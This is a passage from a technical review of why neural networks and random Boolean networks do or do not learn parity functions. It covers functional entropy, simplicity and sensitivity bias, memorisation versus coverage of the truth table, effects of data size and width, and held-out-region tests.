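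For full parity, every network that ignores an input bit has g = 0.5, so additional examples quickly eliminate these networks. Networks that use all the bits and get most rows right are harder to eliminate.

### Functional entropy

Goudarzi and colleagues summarised the frequencies of random Boolean networks in one number, which they call functional entropy:

S = −Σ p_i log2(p_i),

where p_i is the probability that a random network computes function i. The sum is zero if every network computes the same function. It reaches its maximum when all functions are equally frequent, which is 8 bits for the 256 functions of three inputs and 32 bits for five inputs. The four completions in the first example have an entropy of 1.57 bits out of a possible 2.

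They simulated 10,000 random networks for each combination of size N and average connectivity K, and looked for the K with the highest entropy:

| Nodes N | K at the peak, three inputs | K at the peak, five inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

For networks of 5 to 2,000 nodes, the peak followed K = 14.06 × N^(−0.83) + 2.32. Large networks therefore compute the widest range of functions at a K of about 2.3, somewhat above the critical value of 2. As with the earlier results, the true values of K may be half those stated.

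A sample of 10,000 networks cannot give an entropy above log2(10,000), or 13.3 bits, which is well below the 32-bit maximum for five inputs. Goudarzi and colleagues accept that their absolute values are too low, but argue that unbiased sampling still puts the peak in the right place. This argument is safer for three inputs than for five. With five inputs, if most of the sampled networks computed different functions, the estimates would all be close to 13.3 bits and the peak would be hard to locate.

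They use functional entropy to explain why cumulative scores rise with K. This reasonably explains the fit to the training rows, since a search has more ways to fit them when the networks compute many different functions. But entropy does not measure which functions are common. At maximum entropy, all completions are equally frequent and the expected held-out accuracy is exactly 50%. For 20 nodes and five inputs, entropy peaks at K = 5.5, well above the range of 1.5 to 3 in which they reported the best perfect generalisation on parity.

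### Depth can concentrate or spread the frequencies

Mozeika, Li and Saad (2020), in *Space of Functions Computed by Deep-Layered Machines*, calculated the frequencies for very wide random networks as the number of layers grows. The outcome depends on the parts:

| Hidden units or gates | Functions computed at unlimited depth |
|---|---|
| ReLU | constant functions only |
| AND, or OR | a single function |
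| Sign of a weighted sum | all odd functions, equally often |
| Sign, with a constant added to the input | all functions, equally often |
| Majority, with constants and inverted inputs added | all functions, equally often |

As depth increases, the entropy rises and then falls with ReLU units or AND gates, but keeps rising with sign units or majority gates. Reusing the same random weights or connections in every layer gives the same frequencies as drawing new ones for each layer.

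A function is odd here if flipping every input bit flips the output. Parity has this property only when the number of bits is odd. Deep sign networks without a constant input compute only odd functions, so they would compute five-bit parity about once in 65,536 draws and four-bit parity never. Adding the constant input would reduce the five-bit rate to one in 4.3 billion. A statement about how often random networks compute parity therefore means little unless it specifies the units, the depth and the inputs.

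### Weakening the preference for simple functions

Studies have found that random ReLU networks compute simple functions far more often than complex ones. This bias could explain why trained networks generalise, but that was hard to test while nobody could weaken the bias. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues weakened it in networks whose units apply tanh, an S-shaped function, to their weighted sums.

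The main experiments used seven-bit functions and networks with ten hidden layers of 40 units each. The initial weights came from a Gaussian distribution with width set by a parameter, σ. When σ is well above 1, two similar inputs drift apart as they pass through the layers, much as disturbances spread in a Boolean network with a high K. In networks with very wide layers, all functions become equally frequent as depth and σ grow without limit. Changing σ has little effect on ReLU networks.

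To measure simplicity, they wrote the 128 outputs of a truth table in order as one string and applied a Lempel-Ziv measure, which counts the distinct patterns needed to build the string. They call this complexity K, but here it is called C to distinguish it from connectivity. The number of functions roughly doubles with every extra bit of complexity, so nearly all of the 3 × 10^38 seven-bit functions are complex.

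In 100 million random networks with σ = 1, the frequency of a function fell with its complexity C roughly as 2^(−C). The number of functions roughly doubles with each unit of complexity, so simple and complex functions came up about equally often in total. With σ = 8, Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were still 10^25 times as frequent as the average function, but complex functions are so numerous that nearly all the sampled networks computed one.

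They then trained both kinds of network by gradient descent on 64 of the 128 rows, which leaves 2^64 completions, or about 2 × 10^19. For comparison, they included an unbiased learner that picks any of these completions with equal probability. They trained each network from 1,000 different starts, with these results on the other 64 rows:

| Learner | Simple targets | Very complex targets |
|---|---|---|
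| Network with σ = 1 | generalised best | poor |
| Network with σ = 8 | much worse than with σ = 1 | poor |
| Unbiased learner | chance | chance |

The function that training reached most often was typically simpler than the target at σ = 1 and more complex at σ = 8. Size cannot explain the difference, because the two networks had the same layers and the same number of weights. Changing σ could also affect gradient descent, but complex functions were already more frequent at σ = 8 than at σ = 1 before training.

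In another test, Mingard and colleagues discarded every function above a chosen complexity. The unbiased learner then generalised too, and its error was lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity. With σ = 1, raising the limit further made little difference to the trained network because it seldom reached the complex functions.

Mingard and colleagues produced their targets by shuffling strings with different numbers of ones, and they note that this strongly favours unbalanced tables at low complexity. If 120 of the 128 rows have the same answer, a network that always gives that answer is right about 94% of the time. Part of the advantage on simple targets may therefore reflect a preference for constant or nearly constant functions, which does not help on parity.

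### Where parity falls

Parity is one of the simplest functions by Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can compute it, but it has the highest possible sensitivity.

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, proved that sensitivity decides the matter for wide random ReLU networks with long inputs. From any given string, the nearest string with a different answer is on average at least

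√(n / (2π ln n))

bit changes away. That is about 1.9 changes for 100 bits and 4.8 for 1,000 bits. For a randomly chosen function, as for parity, a single change is enough. If the changes are made at random positions, the networks in their simulations needed about n/3 of them to reach a different answer, compared with two for a random function.

A wide random network is unlikely to compute parity because each input bit has little influence on its output. The network's answer is the sign of its numerical output, and parity would require that sign to flip whenever any single bit changes. Changing one of n bits typically moves the output by at most about 2/√n of its usual size. For a hundred bits that is a fifth, so most single-bit changes leave the sign the same.

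De Palma and colleagues conclude that although parity has a short description, random networks compute it with a probability that shrinks exponentially with n. On its own, this is weak evidence that parity is unusually rare, because any particular function is improbable when there are so many possible functions. If all functions of ten bits were equally likely, each would have a probability of 2^(−1024), far below a typical exponentially small probability such as 2^(−10). Held-out accuracy depends on how parity's probability compares with the probabilities of the other functions that fit the same training rows.

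The theorem is also uninformative about small tables, because its formula gives less than one bit change for inputs of five or seven bits and exceeds one only for inputs of about 19 bits or more.

Mingard and colleagues provide evidence at these sizes. They trained the σ = 1 network on four five-bit targets, using 16 of the 32 rows:

| Target, as a column of 32 outputs | What it computes | Trained network |
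|---|---|---|
| 0011 repeated eight times | a copy of the fourth bit | generalised |
| 1001 repeated eight times | 1 if the last two bits are equal | did not generalise well |
| Parity | the parity of all five bits | worse than the unbiased learner |
| An irregular string | no short rule | did not generalise |

The first two targets both consist of four outputs repeated eight times, so their descriptions are about equally short. Yet the second, the reversed XOR of two bits, never appeared in 100 million random networks. This shows only that it is much rarer than one would expect of such a simple function, because 100 million uniform draws from all five-bit functions would also be expected to miss it.

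Neither sensitivity nor description length fully explains the network's bias. The reversed XOR of two bits has a sensitivity of 2, below the average of 2.5 for all five-bit functions, but it is still harder for the network than a copied bit, perhaps because neither of its bits is informative alone.

Mingard and colleagues interpret the below-chance score on full parity as a bias against the function. This fits Thornton's result with a single missing row. However, the five-bit experiment seems to have used only one random choice of 16 training rows, so the size of the effect could partly depend on that sample.

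With seven bits and 100 of the 128 rows in training, the same kind of network generalised well on parity and on the repeated 1001 pattern. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the larger training set may be part of the reason. The logic of exhaustive learning supports this:

| Table and training rows | Wrong rows in a rival function | Chance that it fits all the training rows |
|---|---|---|
| 5 bits, 16 of 32 | 2 (6%) | 24% |
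| 5 bits, 16 of 32 | 3 (9%) | 11% |
| 7 bits, 100 of 128 | 10 (8%) | 1 in 17 million |

A preference for other functions can persist with a small training set but be overcome by a larger one, even when the larger set leaves more possible completions. Here, the larger seven-bit set left 268 million completions, while the five-bit set left 65,536.

This makes parity a poor test of simplicity bias unless the researcher specifies the kind of simplicity. A preference for low sensitivity predicts failure on parity, so failure does not show that a network lacks a preference for simple functions. Success shows that the training rows, the network's design or its initial weights overcame the preference for low sensitivity. Pairing parity with a balanced, low-sensitivity target of similar description length, as in the first two five-bit targets, would separate the two explanations of failure better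 than a parity score alone.

### Sensitivity in transformers and recurrent networks

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) measured sensitivity in two designs that read sequences, transformers and LSTMs. A transformer, the design behind most language models, compares all positions in the string. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, reads one bit at a time and updates a memory.

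The researchers divided sensitivity by the number of bits, which gives 1 for parity and about 0.5 for a typical random function. Most of their tests used 20-bit strings. When they drew all weights uniformly at random between −10 and 10, most transformers had very low sensitivity. The LSTMs' sensitivity was higher but still below 0.5. With the smaller initial weights that practitioners normally use, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was again lower.

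If sensitivity alone determined what a network can learn, both designs should fail on full parity and do better on sparse parity. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained them on 30,000 strings of 40 bits:

| Target | Sensitivity divided by length | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 40 bits | 1 | struggled even to fit the training data | generalised easily |
| Parity of 4 of the 40 bits | 0.1 | generalised | fitted the training data, near chance on new strings |

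The transformer's results match the prediction, while the LSTM's are the opposite. An LSTM can compute full parity by remembering one bit, whether the number of 1s so far is odd, and applying the same update at every position. For sparse parity it must also keep track of which positions matter. Bhattamishra and colleagues say that the low-sensitivity bias does not directly explain the transformers' success on sparse parity, and that they do not know why the LSTMs overfit. Both models learned both tasks at lengths up to 20.

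Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, give a reason why random transformers rarely compute functions like parity. Transformers can represent parity, so the obstacle is not a lack of capacity. Hahn and Rofin instead ask what happens to a transformer that already computes a function when each of its weights changes slightly. With answers written as −1 and +1, they prove that on very long inputs the average squared change in the output is at least about

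(sensitivity) / (number of bits),

provided the transformer is wide enough for its depth. For parity this ratio is 1, the same average change as if every output had dropped to zero, and it stays there however small the change in the weights. For the parity of a fixed number of bits, the ratio shrinks towards zero as the input grows, and the theorem no longer sets a useful limit.

The weights of a transformer that computes parity on long inputs are therefore an isolated point, surrounded by weights that compute something else. Random draws will almost never land on such a point, and gradient descent will have trouble reaching it or staying there. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites a related result from Vasudeva and colleagues, who found that for non-Boolean functions, lower sensitivity went with solutions that tolerate larger changes to the weights.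 Hahn and Rofin's theorem concerns the limit of long inputs, so it does not rule out broad regions of weights that compute five-bit parity.

### How far sampling predicts trained networks

These frequencies may also matter for trained networks, even though gradient descent does not draw networks at random. Mingard and colleagues cite an earlier comparison, across several designs and datasets, which found that to a first approximation gradient descent reaches each function as often as random sampling that keeps only the networks that fit the training data.

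For seven-bit functions they checked a coarser version. They predicted how complex the trained networks' functions would be by multiplying the frequency of each level of complexity before training by the chance that the most accurate functions at that level would fit the training rows. They measured the gap between prediction and result with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It averaged 0.27 for σ = 1 and 0.28 for σ = 8, compared with 2.26 between the two kinds of trained network. The prediction is therefore accurate enough to tell the two kinds apart, but it applies to groups of functions and does not estimate how often training finds parity.

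Bhattamishra and colleagues found similar agreement when they trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels. Both fitted all the labels, and the transformers again learned less sensitive functions. But no one would have predicted from the sampled sensitivities that LSTMs would learn 40-bit parity and fail on the sparse version.

Direct sampling is least useful for this kind of target. Even at five bits, 100 million draws are too few to measure how often a function of average frequency appears. With 64 training rows, a sampler that drew all functions equally often would need about 2 × 10^19 draws to find one that fits. Gradient descent can still fit the rows, but when random draws almost never produce a function that fits, the one it finds may depend on the path it takes.

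The frequencies also depend on how the weights are drawn. A low frequency under one distribution is evidence about networks that start from that distribution, but a network of the same design can learn parity when its starting weights are drawn differently, as in the experiments of Abbe and colleagues.

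## Gradient-trained networks on random subsets of inputs

Researchers who train networks on parity by gradient descent usually draw both the training and test strings at random, with repetition allowed. When the strings are short, most test strings also appear in training, so a network can score well by memorising answers.

### How much of the table a sample covers

A single draw misses a given n-bit string with probability 1 − 2^(−n). After N draws, the expected share of the truth table that has appeared at least once is

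1 − (1 − 2^(−n))^N.

A memoriser's expected score on the test strings is halfway between this share and 100%. With 8,000 training examples, the figures are:

| Input bits | Rows in the table | Share covered | Memoriser's expected test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 99.96% | 99.98% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 86% | 93% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 39% | 69% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 11% | 56% |
| 18 | 262,144 | 3% | 52% |

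At ten bits, 8,000 random draws miss fewer than one string on average, so even a perfect test score is no evidence that the network learned a rule. At 12 bits, a memoriser would make about 57 errors on 800 test strings, so a score of 93% is no evidence of a rule either, though a perfect score would be evidence against memorisation. By 16 bits, memorising the training strings barely improves the test score.

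### Parities over half of the bits

Paren used a sparse parity in which half of the input bits count towards the answer. With 16 input bits, the answer is the parity of eight of them, which can be chosen in 12,870 ways.

One of the two designs was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain feedforward network, with two hidden layers of 320 ReLU units. The other was a transformer with three blocks, which read each bit as one symbol in a sequence and had about 35 times as many weights. Each training step used 256 examples, and training stopped after 10,000 steps or when training accuracy reached 99.99%. The results are averages over at least five runs.

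With 8,000 examples, both networks reached perfect test accuracy at 16 bits. A memoriser would have scored 56%, so neither network was simply storing whole strings. Both must have found which eight bits matter, but they may not have learned to count them. Eight bits have only 256 combinations, and each appears about 31 times in 8,000 examples. A network that ignored the other eight bits could store an answer for each combination and get every 16-bit string right.

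More data helped the MLP. With 80,000 examples it reliably learned parities on strings of up to 22 bits, although such a sample covers only 2% of the table. The transformer did best with 8,000 examples and got worse with more. These are its results at 18 bits:

| Training examples | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Memoriser's expected test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 50.5% |
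| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 51.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 54.4% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 63.1% |

Test accuracy is close to chance in both the top and bottom rows, but for different reasons. With 2,400 examples, the transformer memorised the training set, fitting nearly all of its answers but getting little more than half of the new strings right. With 80,000 examples, optimisation failed, and the transformer could not fit even the training set. Both training sets contained enough information to identify the rule, since Gaussian elimination would identify an 18-bit parity from about 20 examples.

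The 75.7% average for 8,000 examples is harder to interpret. It could mean that every run learned something useful, or that about half of the runs learned the parity and the others stayed at chance. The learning probability would distinguish these cases, but Paren reports averages.

### Why more examples can slow training

In these experiments, a larger training set meant fewer passes over each example. In 10,000 steps a network goes through a set of 2,400 examples about 1,067 times, but a set of 80,000 only 32 times. Paren therefore ran the transformer again with the number of steps in proportion to the training set, so that it saw each example about 320 times:

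| Training examples | Steps | 18 bits: training, test | 22 bits: training, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 3,000 | 81.7%, 49.4% | 83.1%, 49.5% |
| 8,000 | 10,000 | 86.7%, 70.5% | 82.2%, 50.6% |
| 24,000 | 30,000 | 79.2%, 61.0% | 90.4%, 59.7% |
| 80,000 | 100,000 | 100%, 100% | 87.6%, 60.0% |
| 240,000 | 300,000 | 100%, 100% | 77.1%, 70.2% |

With 80,000 training examples of 18 bits, the transformer went from chance to perfect accuracy when trained for ten times as many steps, so its earlier failure was due to too little training time. The longest strings it learned reliably were 14 bits with 2,400 examples and 20 bits with 240,000.

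Paren argues that larger sets still slow the transformer down, because at 22 bits its training accuracy was lower with 240,000 examples than with 24,000. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of the 90.4% training accuracy on the smaller set came from storing answers, as the test accuracy of 59.7% shows, and 240,000 answers are harder to store than 24,000. The larger set gave higher accuracy on new strings. Small differences also call for caution, since both experiments used 10,000 steps for 8,000 examples, yet the average test accuracy at 18 bits was 75.7% in one and 70.5% in the other.

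The results on shorter strings are better evidence that extra data can slow training. At 14 bits, a sample of 80,000 contains about 99% of all possible strings. After 10,000 steps, the transformer averaged 90% accuracy on both these examples and the test. With 8,000 examples, which cover 39% of the possible strings, it scored 100%.

Paren also trained the transformer on new random strings at every step. It failed at 12 bits, with 50% accuracy in training and testing. Paren describes this as training without repetition, but only 4,096 strings of 12 bits exist. A full run draws 2.56 million examples, so each string appears about 625 times. The transformer reached 97.5% when trained on a fixed set of 80,000 examples, which also contains nearly every 12-bit string. Neither coverage nor the number of repetitions explains the difference in accuracy.

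The main remaining difference is that a fixed sample is uneven. Its 12-bit strings appear about 20 times on average, but some appear 12 times and others 28. Single bits are therefore slightly correlated with the answer by chance, and these correlations push the weights in the same direction on every pass. With fresh samples, the correlations differ from step to step and largely cancel out.

This fits the explanation in *Less Data, Faster Training* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) for similar speedups across several algorithmic tasks, network designs and training methods. The paper argues that sampling biases, which are stronger in small datasets, help a network's layers grow appropriately. In parity, such biases point to the wrong answers on unseen rows, as in Thornton's decision trees, but they may still help a network start learning, provided it later stops relying on them.

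A network can therefore benefit from starting with less data. With 80,000 examples and 10,000 steps, Paren got the best results by training the transformer on a tenth of the examples for the first 90% of the steps and on all of them for the rest.

When Paren made some of the training answers wrong, the MLP often fitted the wrong answers and did badly on new strings. The transformer was more likely to learn the parity anyway, but string length affected it more. Paren found a similar contrast in datasets that combined several parities. Training differences, as well as the designs, may explain the contrast, because the transformer was trained with two standard measures against overfitting, weight decay (which steadily shrinks the weights) and dropout (which randomly switches off units), and the MLP was trained with neither.

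### Parities of every prefix

Ma (2026), in *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning*, trained networks to output the parity of every prefix of a string, including the empty prefix. For the input 1011, the outputs are 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1. A task of length 12 therefore has 11 input bits, 2,048 possible strings and 12 outputs, the first of which is always 0.

The task provides more training signal than ordinary parity does. Each output is the XOR of the previous output and one new bit, so the training answers include every intermediate result. A network can learn the short prefixes first and build on them.

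Ma compared a small transformer with a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position and combines neighbouring values. A run counted as successful if, at some point in 120 passes through the training set, it got all 12 outputs right on at least 80% of held-out strings. The convolutional network needed about 349 training examples for half of its runs to succeed, and the transformer needed about 1,111.

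The number of examples that the transformer needed rose with length, but much more slowly than the table:

| Network | Length | Input bits | Examples for half the runs to succeed | Share of the table covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 12 | 11 | 349 | 16% |
| Transformer | 12 | 11 | 1,111 | 42% |
| Transformer | 16 | 15 | 2,600 | 8% |
| Transformer | 20 | 19 | 9,300 | 1.8% |
| Transformer | 24 | 23 | about 30,000 | 0.4% |

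Ma estimated the last value without a full set of runs. From length 12 to length 24, the table grows 4,096-fold, while the required sample grows about 27-fold. A fixed training fraction such as 10% is therefore too small at length 12 and far larger than needed at length 20. Anshelevich and colleagues found a similar pattern for bitwise XOR.

These thresholds also depend on training time. A limit of 120 passes gives smaller training sets fewer steps, about 360 for 349 examples and 1,080 for 1,111. When Ma trained transformers for about 4,000 steps at length 12, 256 examples were enough for nearly perfect test accuracy on the four longest prefixes. The transformer can therefore learn from far fewer than the 1,111 examples it needs under this particular 120-pass schedule.

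### The same training set, different answers

With only 64 examples at length 12, the transformers memorised. Ma trained 100 of them on the same 64 strings, varying only the initial weights and the randomness in training. All 100 fitted every training answer, and on the 1,984 other strings they got 70.7% of the outputs right. That looks like partial generalisation until the outputs are split according to whether the prefix appeared in training:

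| Prefix length | Prefixes seen in training | Accuracy on seen prefixes | Accuracy on unseen prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 of 16 | 77.8% | none unseen |
| 5 | 27 of 32 | 76.3% | 48.7% |
| 7 | 49 of 128 | 69.6% | 47.6% |
| 9 | 62 of 512 | 66.4% | 48.5% |
| 11 | 64 of 2,048 | no held-out cases | 49.2% |

The networks did better than chance on most of the prefixes they had seen and slightly worse than chance on nearly all the others. A held-out string can therefore be new as a whole even though the training set already contains much of what the network needs to answer it. One would expect accuracy on unseen prefixes to fall below 50% if the networks relied partly on similarity, but the small shortfall here comes from a single training set.

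The 64 strings contained enough information to find the rule, since Ma ran elimination on them and recovered a rule that was right on all 2,048 strings. The networks, however, filled in the rest of the table differently from one another. For the four longest prefixes, their outputs on held-out strings were almost always close to 0 or 1, yet two networks gave the same answer only about 62% of the time. The most similar pair agreed on about 72%.

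This suggests a check for researchers who don't know the right answers. If several networks fit the same data but confidently disagree on new inputs, most of them must be wrong about the rule. Agreement is weaker evidence, because networks of the same design can be biased towards the same wrong completion.

### Losing the rule after learning it

Ma's transformers could also lose a rule after learning it. In one experiment, 16 of them trained on the same 1,280 examples of length 12 for 600 passes. All reached 80% whole-string accuracy, after between 65 and 337 passes. All 16 later fell below 50% and then climbed back above 80% at least once.

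Whole-string accuracy makes these falls look larger than they are. If each of the 12 outputs is right 94% of the time and errors are independent, only 48% of strings are entirely right. For the same reason, the accuracy of individual outputs rises well before whole-string accuracy. When a network's accuracy fell, the outputs for the longest prefixes failed first, and those for short prefixes usually stayed correct.

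A larger experiment shows how much depends on when a researcher stops training. After 150 passes, 1,200 transformers trained on 1,280 examples had these histories:

| History by pass 150 | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Never reached 80% | 21% |
| Reached 80% and never fell below 50% | 12% |
| Fell below 50% and were still there | 22% |
| Fell below 50% and were back above 80% | 35% |
| Fell below 50% and ended in between | 10% |

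At this point, 22% of the runs would fail a test even though they had earlier answered at least 80% of held-out strings correctly. At length 20, with 24,576 examples, the same was true of half of all runs, and none had stayed above 50% after first reaching 80%. The convolutional network in Ma's comparison stayed accurate once it had learned the rule.

These losses seem to come partly from steps that are too large. Ma trained 90 pairs of transformers that were identical until they reached 80%, then gradually lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, for one member of each pair. In the 84 pairs that reached 80%, 56 of the constant-rate networks later fell below 50%, compared with 29 of the networks whose rate was lowered. At the end of training, 59 of the constant-rate networks and 79 of the others were above 80%. Both members of a pair had the same data and network design,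 so a low final score does not necessarily mean that the data or the network was unsuitable for learning the rule.

### Why extra units can help

Gradient descent may not find a solution in a small network, so the advice of Anshelevich and colleagues to use the smallest sufficient network can fail with this method.

In *Learnability of the Boolean Innerproduct in Deep Neural Networks*, Erdal and Schwenker (2022) trained two network designs on full parity for five to nine bits. They trained on the whole truth table, so the networks only had to fit the answers. The small network had as many hidden units as input bits, which is just enough to count the ones. The large network had a hidden unit for every string with an odd number of ones, or 256 units for nine bits. Across 100 runs at each length, the large network averaged 95% to 97% accuracy. The small network's accuracy was lower and fell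 steadily as the strings got longer.

The large network in that experiment has room for a complete lookup table, so its success shows only that extra units make fitting easier. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) tested whether extra units also help with new strings, using about 200,000 training runs on sparse parity. They varied the number of hidden units from 10 to 100,000 and the number of examples from 100 to a million. Wider networks succeeded more often, needed fewer examples and took fewer steps. Bounds based on the number of available functions predict the opposite.

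Their explanation is that a wide network searches many starting points in parallel. Suppose that four of 50 bits matter and that each hidden unit starts with connections to ten random bits. About one unit in 1,100 will be connected to all four relevant bits. A network with 100 units has a 9% chance of containing such a unit, while a network with 5,000 units has a 99% chance. That unit has to find the four bits among ten (210 possibilities) rather than among 50 (230,300 possibilities), so it needs fewer examples. Edelman and colleagues prove a version of this for networks whose units start with few connections, and their experiments with ordinary initial weights gave similar results.

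They also derive a limit from the statistical-query model. For some parity of k out of n bits, training with noisy gradients has a chance of success of at most roughly

2 × (parameters) × (steps) × (examples) / (number of ways to choose k bits from n).

Ten relevant bits can be chosen from 50 in about 10 billion ways. A network with 1,000 parameters, 1,000 training steps and 1,000 examples could therefore succeed at most about a fifth of the time on the hardest of these parities. Doubling any of the three quantities doubles the limit, so a larger network can make up for a shortage of data. The formula ignores logarithmic factors and gives no useful limit for small problems.

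Edelman and colleagues also found that more data sometimes made training slower or less likely to succeed, and Paren later found the same with transformers. In Edelman and colleagues' MLPs, this effect disappeared when the networks were wide enough.

More recent work qualifies the claim that wider is always better. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, point out that extra units are of little use if they all respond in the same way. They measure *effective width*, roughly the number of independent patterns of activity needed to reproduce the outputs of all the hidden units. Once the relevant k bits are known, a network can compute their parity with a number of units proportional to k, however long the string. To find those bits in a string of n, it needs far more variety. In their idealised model, with constants and logarithmic factors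 left out, learning becomes possible when

(effective width) × (examples) ≈ n^(k−1).

For three bits out of 50, the product of the effective width and the number of examples needed is about 2,500. A network with an effective width of 5 would need about 500 examples, and one with an effective width of 25 would need about 100. But once the effective width exceeds the number of examples, the output weights may be able to fit the whole training set without any change to the hidden units.

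Singh and colleagues saw signs of this in networks learning three-bit parities in ten-bit strings. As effective width increased, the networks fitted their training data in fewer steps, but the time they needed to reach high test accuracy fell at first and then rose. The suggested reason is that quick memorisation removes the training error, and with it the signal the hidden units need to learn which bits matter. Runs with stronger weight decay came closest to the best combination of width and speed. The experiment is small, and its measure of effective width is an upper estimate, so the exact turning point means little.

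The older advice and the newer results concern different stages of learning. Anshelevich and colleagues considered only networks that already fitted the training set, and a small network has fewer wrong ways to fit it. Gradient descent must first find a fit, and extra units raise the chance that some of them start close to the relevant bits. The extra units can still store answers, but whether they do depends on how quickly memorisation removes the training error, which weight decay and sample size both affect. Being wide enough to memorise therefore does not by itself make a network more likely to have done so.

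Small networks can also learn parities. Paren trained an MLP with about 2,000 weights on fresh random strings, and it reliably learned parities on up to 18 bits. The network has far too few weights to store a separate entry for each of the 262,144 possible 18-bit strings, though it would have enough for a table over the nine relevant bits.

### Generators that learn parity rules

Wang and colleagues trained image generators on 36-bit patterns in which every group has an even number of ones. Their main models were diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from corrupted patterns and then generate new ones from pure noise. The researchers recorded the training step at which more than 90% of the generated patterns obeyed the rule, and the step at which more than 10% were copies of training examples. They call the interval between these steps the *innovation window*, because the model then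 produces patterns that are both valid and new.

The time needed to learn the rule depends mostly on the size of the groups. With 4,096 training patterns, it took about 1,000 steps for groups of two, 10,000 for groups of three and 100,000 for groups of four. Groups of six were unreliable, and no model learned the rule for groups of nine or more within a million steps. The time before copying starts hardly depends on the rule. For N training patterns it is about

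35 × N^1.14 steps,

which gives roughly 95,000 steps for 1,024 patterns and 460,000 for 4,096.

The size of the training set can determine whether a model learns the rule. With groups of six, the model started copying before it had learned the rule when trained on 1,024 or 2,048 patterns, but it learned the rule when trained on 4,096 or more. Larger models both learned the rule and started copying sooner, so the time between the two did not necessarily increase with model size. GPT-style models, which generate one bit at a time, went through the same two stages much faster. With 4,096 patterns and groups of three, they went from copying little to copying almost everything within a few thousand steps.

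A rule can involve many bits without being hard for these models to learn. Wang and colleagues also tried a rule that exactly K of the 36 bits must be 1. This rule involves every bit, yet the diffusion model learned it about as quickly as parity on groups of two. When a pattern has too many ones, changing any one of them to 0 brings it closer to the required count, whereas with parity, whether a bit should change depends on all the other bits in its group.

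The new patterns give less evidence of a parity rule than their number suggests. For groups of up to 12 bits, Wang and colleagues found that nearly all the valid groups in the generated patterns had already appeared in training, so the models were mostly combining familiar groups in new ways. The coverage calculation shows that this overlap was almost inevitable. There are only 32 valid groups of six bits, and 4,096 training patterns contain each of them about 768 times. Even for groups of 12, the training set includes more than 99% of the valid ones. A model could therefore store the valid groups and recombine them without learning the parity rule.

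Groups of 18 are a real test of generalisation because the training set contains only about 6% of the valid groups. At that size, about half of the generated groups that were not copies of training examples obeyed the rule, as random groups would.

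## Held-out regions and planted easier rules

Randomly chosen training rows usually rule out easier rules. Take the parity of three bits in a 15-bit string. A rule that ignores one of the three bits is wrong on half of all strings, so the chance that it fits ten random training rows is about 1 in 1,000. A network that scores 100% on the remaining rows may still have a strong preference for easier rules, because the training rows had already ruled them out. Random test rows can also make an easier rule hard to detect if it is nearly right, since a rule that is wrong on 1% of strings scores about 99%.

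To get around this, researchers can withhold a whole region of the truth table, so that an easier rule fits every training row and fails only in that region. They can also set up the data so that an easier but less accurate rule competes with the intended one.

### Freezing one bit

For this kind of test it helps to write bits as +1 and −1, with −1 standing for a one. Parity is then the product of the bits, since each −1 reverses the sign. Suppose the target is x1x2x3 and training contains only strings with x1 = +1:

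| x1, x2, x3 | In training? | Target x1x2x3 | Easier rule x2x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | yes | +1 | +1 |
| +1, +1, −1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| +1, −1, +1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| +1, −1, −1 | yes | +1 | +1 |
| −1, +1, +1 | no | −1 | +1 |
| −1, +1, −1 | no | +1 | −1 |
| −1, −1, +1 | no | +1 | −1 |
| −1, −1, −1 | no | −1 | +1 |

The easier rule, x2x3, fits every training row but is wrong on every unseen one. More data of the same kind doesn't help. Adding 12 irrelevant bits increases the training set to 16,384 rows, and x2x3 still fits them all.

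Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, used this design to study how networks handle a bit that is always +1 in training. A network that ignores this bit answers each held-out string as if the bit were still +1. It is therefore right exactly when the bit makes no difference, so its held-out accuracy is one minus the bit's influence (the probability that flipping the bit changes the answer). This accuracy is zero for parity, where the influence is 1, and 50% for the AND of two bits, where the influence is one half. A score of 50% on AND can therefore come from ignoring a bit rather than from guessing. In the experiments, the errors of MLPs and transformers followed the influence quite closely.

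### The minimum-degree interpolator

Any function of +1 and −1 bits can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of bits. For example, the majority of three bits is (x1 + x2 + x3 − x1x2x3)/2, which has degree 3 because its longest product has three bits. An interpolator is any function that matches the target on all the training rows. It is like a completion of the truth table, except that its outputs on unseen rows can be any number.

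Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, define the *minimum-degree interpolator* as the function that fits the training data with the least weight on the longest products, then on the next longest, and so on, where weight is the sum of squared coefficients. There is always exactly one such function. For the target x1x2 + x1x3x4 with x1 frozen at +1, both x1x2 + x3x4 and x2 + x3x4 fit and have degree 2, but x2 + x3x4 is the minimum-degree interpolator because it has only one product of two bits.

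A minimum-degree interpolator never uses a frozen bit. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves this by replacing the frozen bit with +1, which leaves the fit unchanged and shortens some of the products. The same argument applies to longer inputs if the extra positions always held +1 in training.

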